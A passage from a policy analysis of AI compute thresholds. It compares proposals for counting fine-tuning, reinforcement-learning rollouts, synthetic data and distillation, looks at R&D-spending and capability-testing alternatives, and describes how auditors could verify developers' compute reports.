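Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose changing which compute counts or lowering the threshold when a developer uses a method that saves training compute. They wrote while Executive Order 14110 was still in force, and it was unclear whether the order's threshold included fine-tuning.

They recommend counting fine-tuning only if it exceeds 15% of the model's original training compute, in one run or several combined. They chose this figure because a scaling law implies that about 14.4% more compute lowers a model's prediction error by 2%, enough to distinguish a real improvement from noise. The exemption would spare the many people who make small changes to open models.

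The scaling law describes pre-training, so it is a poor guide to reinforcement learning. R1-Zero, for example, improved greatly with well under 15% extra compute. The European and state rules already include fine-tuning, so adopting the 15% rule now would loosen them.

The cut-off would also make it more important whether rollouts count. Suppose a model takes 9.0 × 10²⁵ operations to pre-train, 1.2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement-learning updates and 0.4 × 10²⁵ for rollouts. If rollouts count, post-training is 18% of the original compute, so all of it is included and the total is 10.6 × 10²⁵. If they don't, post-training is 13%, so none of it is included and the total is 9.0 × 10²⁵, which is below the state threshold.

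One remedy that Pistillo and Villalobos suggest for distillation is that a student could inherit the legal status of a teacher above the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. A regulator would then need to know only whether the teacher was above the threshold, which is easier to find out than its exact compute. New York's original law had a similar rule.

The other remedy would lower the threshold tenfold for models that learn from other models, to 10²⁴ in the EU and 10²⁵ in the United States. No one would have to divide a teacher's compute among its students, but the factor of ten is uncertain. Pistillo and Villalobos derive it partly from how much smaller students can be than their teachers. In another of their comparisons, the best distilled models matched ordinary models while using 60% less compute, which would justify lowering the threshold only 2.5-fold.

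A regulator would also have to decide how much teaching triggers the lower threshold. Many developers now use some synthetic data, so a strict reading could make the lower threshold the norm. If it applied to every developer, the forecast by Kumar and Manning implies that the EU's presumption would cover roughly 50 more models at the end of 2026.

Pistillo and Villalobos would also adjust for heavy inference after release. If a model trained with 10²⁴ operations uses a thousand times the standard amount of compute per request, they would treat it as if training had taken about 10²⁶. They doubt regulators could enforce this for mathematics and coding, where small models gain the most from longer thinking and regulators would have to monitor hundreds of models. A model's legal status could also change with a user's settings. This adjustment concerns requests to a finished model, so it wouldn't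 settle how to count rollouts.

### Regulating the developer

Epoch AI suggests that regulators could avoid some disputes over definitions by regulating organisations. If a law applied to companies whose annual R&D spending passed a set amount, it wouldn't matter whether a rollout counted as training or inference, because it would be R&D either way. For closely related models, Casper and colleagues mention the similar option of regulating the developer or the whole model family.

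On Denain and Wu's figures, a law covering any company that spent more than $100 million a year on R&D compute would have covered OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent only about $30 million on all its final runs combined, so neither would have had a model that crossed a $100 million per-model threshold.

The state laws already use revenue, but only to decide which frontier developers have heavier duties. A company with revenue above $500 million still has none of these duties if its models stay below 10²⁶ operations. Letting either revenue or compute trigger the duties would close this gap, but it would also cover large companies that build only modest models, unless the laws set some minimum for the models too.

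Revenue is a poor measure of how much research a developer does. A well-funded company may have no product yet, and a large retailer may do little AI research. R&D spending is closer to the activity that legislators want to regulate, but accountants would then have some of the disputes that engineers have now. For example, a company could move the cost of employees' use of its models, or part of the cost of a shared cluster, out of R&D.

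A small company that distils another company's model could also spend too little to be covered. The law would need to define "developer" to include partners, as Casper and colleagues propose, so that companies working together couldn't split their spending to stay under the limit.

### Testing abilities, with compute as a trigger

Laws could also use compute only as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler suggest, to decide which models need testing, and base the heavier duties on the test results. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes compute thresholds as this kind of trigger. The EU comes close to this, because compute creates only a presumption there. A law that relied more on tests could set the trigger lower, so that a dispute over how to count rollouts would decide only whether a developer had to run the tests.

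Testing also captures abilities that don't come from training compute. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, where access to tools and databases makes Anthropic's model a much more capable programming assistant. Regulators would need to test models with such tools and with enough tokens to show what they can do.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit a model's abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training. Testing a model after training may also be too late if the developer is already using it internally. Their treaty would partly address this by letting the monitoring body request saved versions of a model during a run and pause the run if the results are worrying.

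Tests during training suit reinforcement learning well because the developer already saves successive versions of the model. But they would take more staff than checking a number. A low trigger would also cover many models, so the first round of tests would have to take little work.

### What an auditor could check

Every proposal that depends on a count needs records that outsiders can verify. Cluster records give only an upper limit on a job's operations. Token counts give a closer estimate, but the developer supplies them.

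By comparing the two, an auditor could detect a very large omission but not a moderate one. For R1-Zero, the tokens imply about 4% utilisation, within the 1–10% that Denain and Wu assume. An implied figure of 0.1% would suggest that the developer had left out most of the tokens. But if DeepSeek had reported only 40% of the operations, the implied figure would still have been 1.6%, within the assumed range.

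Training code and data would help more. Scher and colleagues would require developers to show inspectors the code and data for any run above 10²² operations. An auditor could start with the synthetic text in the training data and trace it back to the jobs that generated it. Discarded text wouldn't appear in the data, but the code might show how the samples were filtered. If the filter kept the best tenth, the auditor could multiply the number of synthetic tokens in the training data by ten to estimate how many were generated.

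Job logs usually carry the developer's own labels. An auditor could test the labels by checking where the output went, since answers to customers leave the company and rollouts go to the training software. On shared hardware, the log would have to record where the output of each request went.

An auditor could check that a log of rollouts is genuine by rerunning part of the work, a method the draft treaty includes for declared workloads. Reinforcement-learning software often stores the probability of each token, so an auditor with the right version of the model could recompute those probabilities in a single forward pass over each answer and compare them, allowing for small numerical differences. A match would confirm that a declared answer came from the declared model, but it wouldn't reveal rollouts that the developer hadn't declared.

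Detecting those would require evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's records. Scher and colleagues list measurements of power, heat and network traffic among the possible methods. They point out that training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables could limit a cluster to inference. They don't report tests of these methods on rollouts, and they describe verification research as at an early stage.

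Slow cables probably wouldn't prevent rollouts, which consist of inference. The generating machines need only a new copy of the parameters after each update. A model with 32 billion parameters in 16-bit form takes up 64 gigabytes, which would transfer in about 20 seconds at 25 gigabits per second, the speed above which the treaty treats separate machines as one cluster. The rollout stage for a model of this size takes 15 to 20 minutes, so a transfer several times slower would still be tolerable. Sending only the values that changed, as the *ROSE* system does, would shorten the transfer further.

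The traffic might still reveal rollouts, because a cluster that serves customers would rarely need new parameters every 20 minutes. Power use might also follow a regular cycle in a synchronous system, falling as the last long answers finish. That pattern would be less clear in an asynchronous system, or if the same chips also handled customers' requests. Synthetic-data generation would be harder to detect than rollouts, because the parameters don't change.

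### The proposals on the four workloads

The table compares the proposals on the workloads that don't fit neatly into training or inference.

| Proposal | Rollouts | Synthetic data | Distillation | Evaluation runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count everything (Casper and colleagues) | Counted, including discarded ones | Counted, unless free and open | Teacher's training and running counted, unless free and open | Counted, unless they only reduce risk |
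| Separate post-training limit (Scher and colleagues) | Probably counted | Method reviewed in runs above 10²²; generation not clearly counted | Teacher's compute not clearly counted | Not counted, since no parameters change |
| Adjusted thresholds (Pistillo and Villalobos) | Not addressed | Treated as distillation if a teacher wrote the data | Student inherits the teacher's status or has a lower threshold | Not addressed |
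| Threshold on R&D spending | Included | Included, at the price paid if bought | Own teacher included; another company's at the price paid | Included |
| Tests, with compute as a trigger | Affect only whether testing starts | Affects only whether testing starts | Tests measure what the student learned | Provide the evidence for further duties |

A threshold on R&D spending is the simplest way to deal with rollouts, but it can miss a small company that trains its model on the outputs of someone else's. Capability tests are less simple but handle this case better, because they measure the model however it was trained. A law could combine the two by requiring tests when either spending or compute passes a fairly low limit.

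Regulators could also settle much of the dispute over counting without adopting any of these proposals. They could require developers to count every forward pass that produces or scores text for a later parameter update, including passes for samples that are discarded. This would cover rollouts, private synthetic data and running reward models, but it would cover ordinary tests only if a model later trained on the transcripts. The European Commission could add a sentence saying this to its guidelines, while California's technology department can only recommend one to the Legislature.
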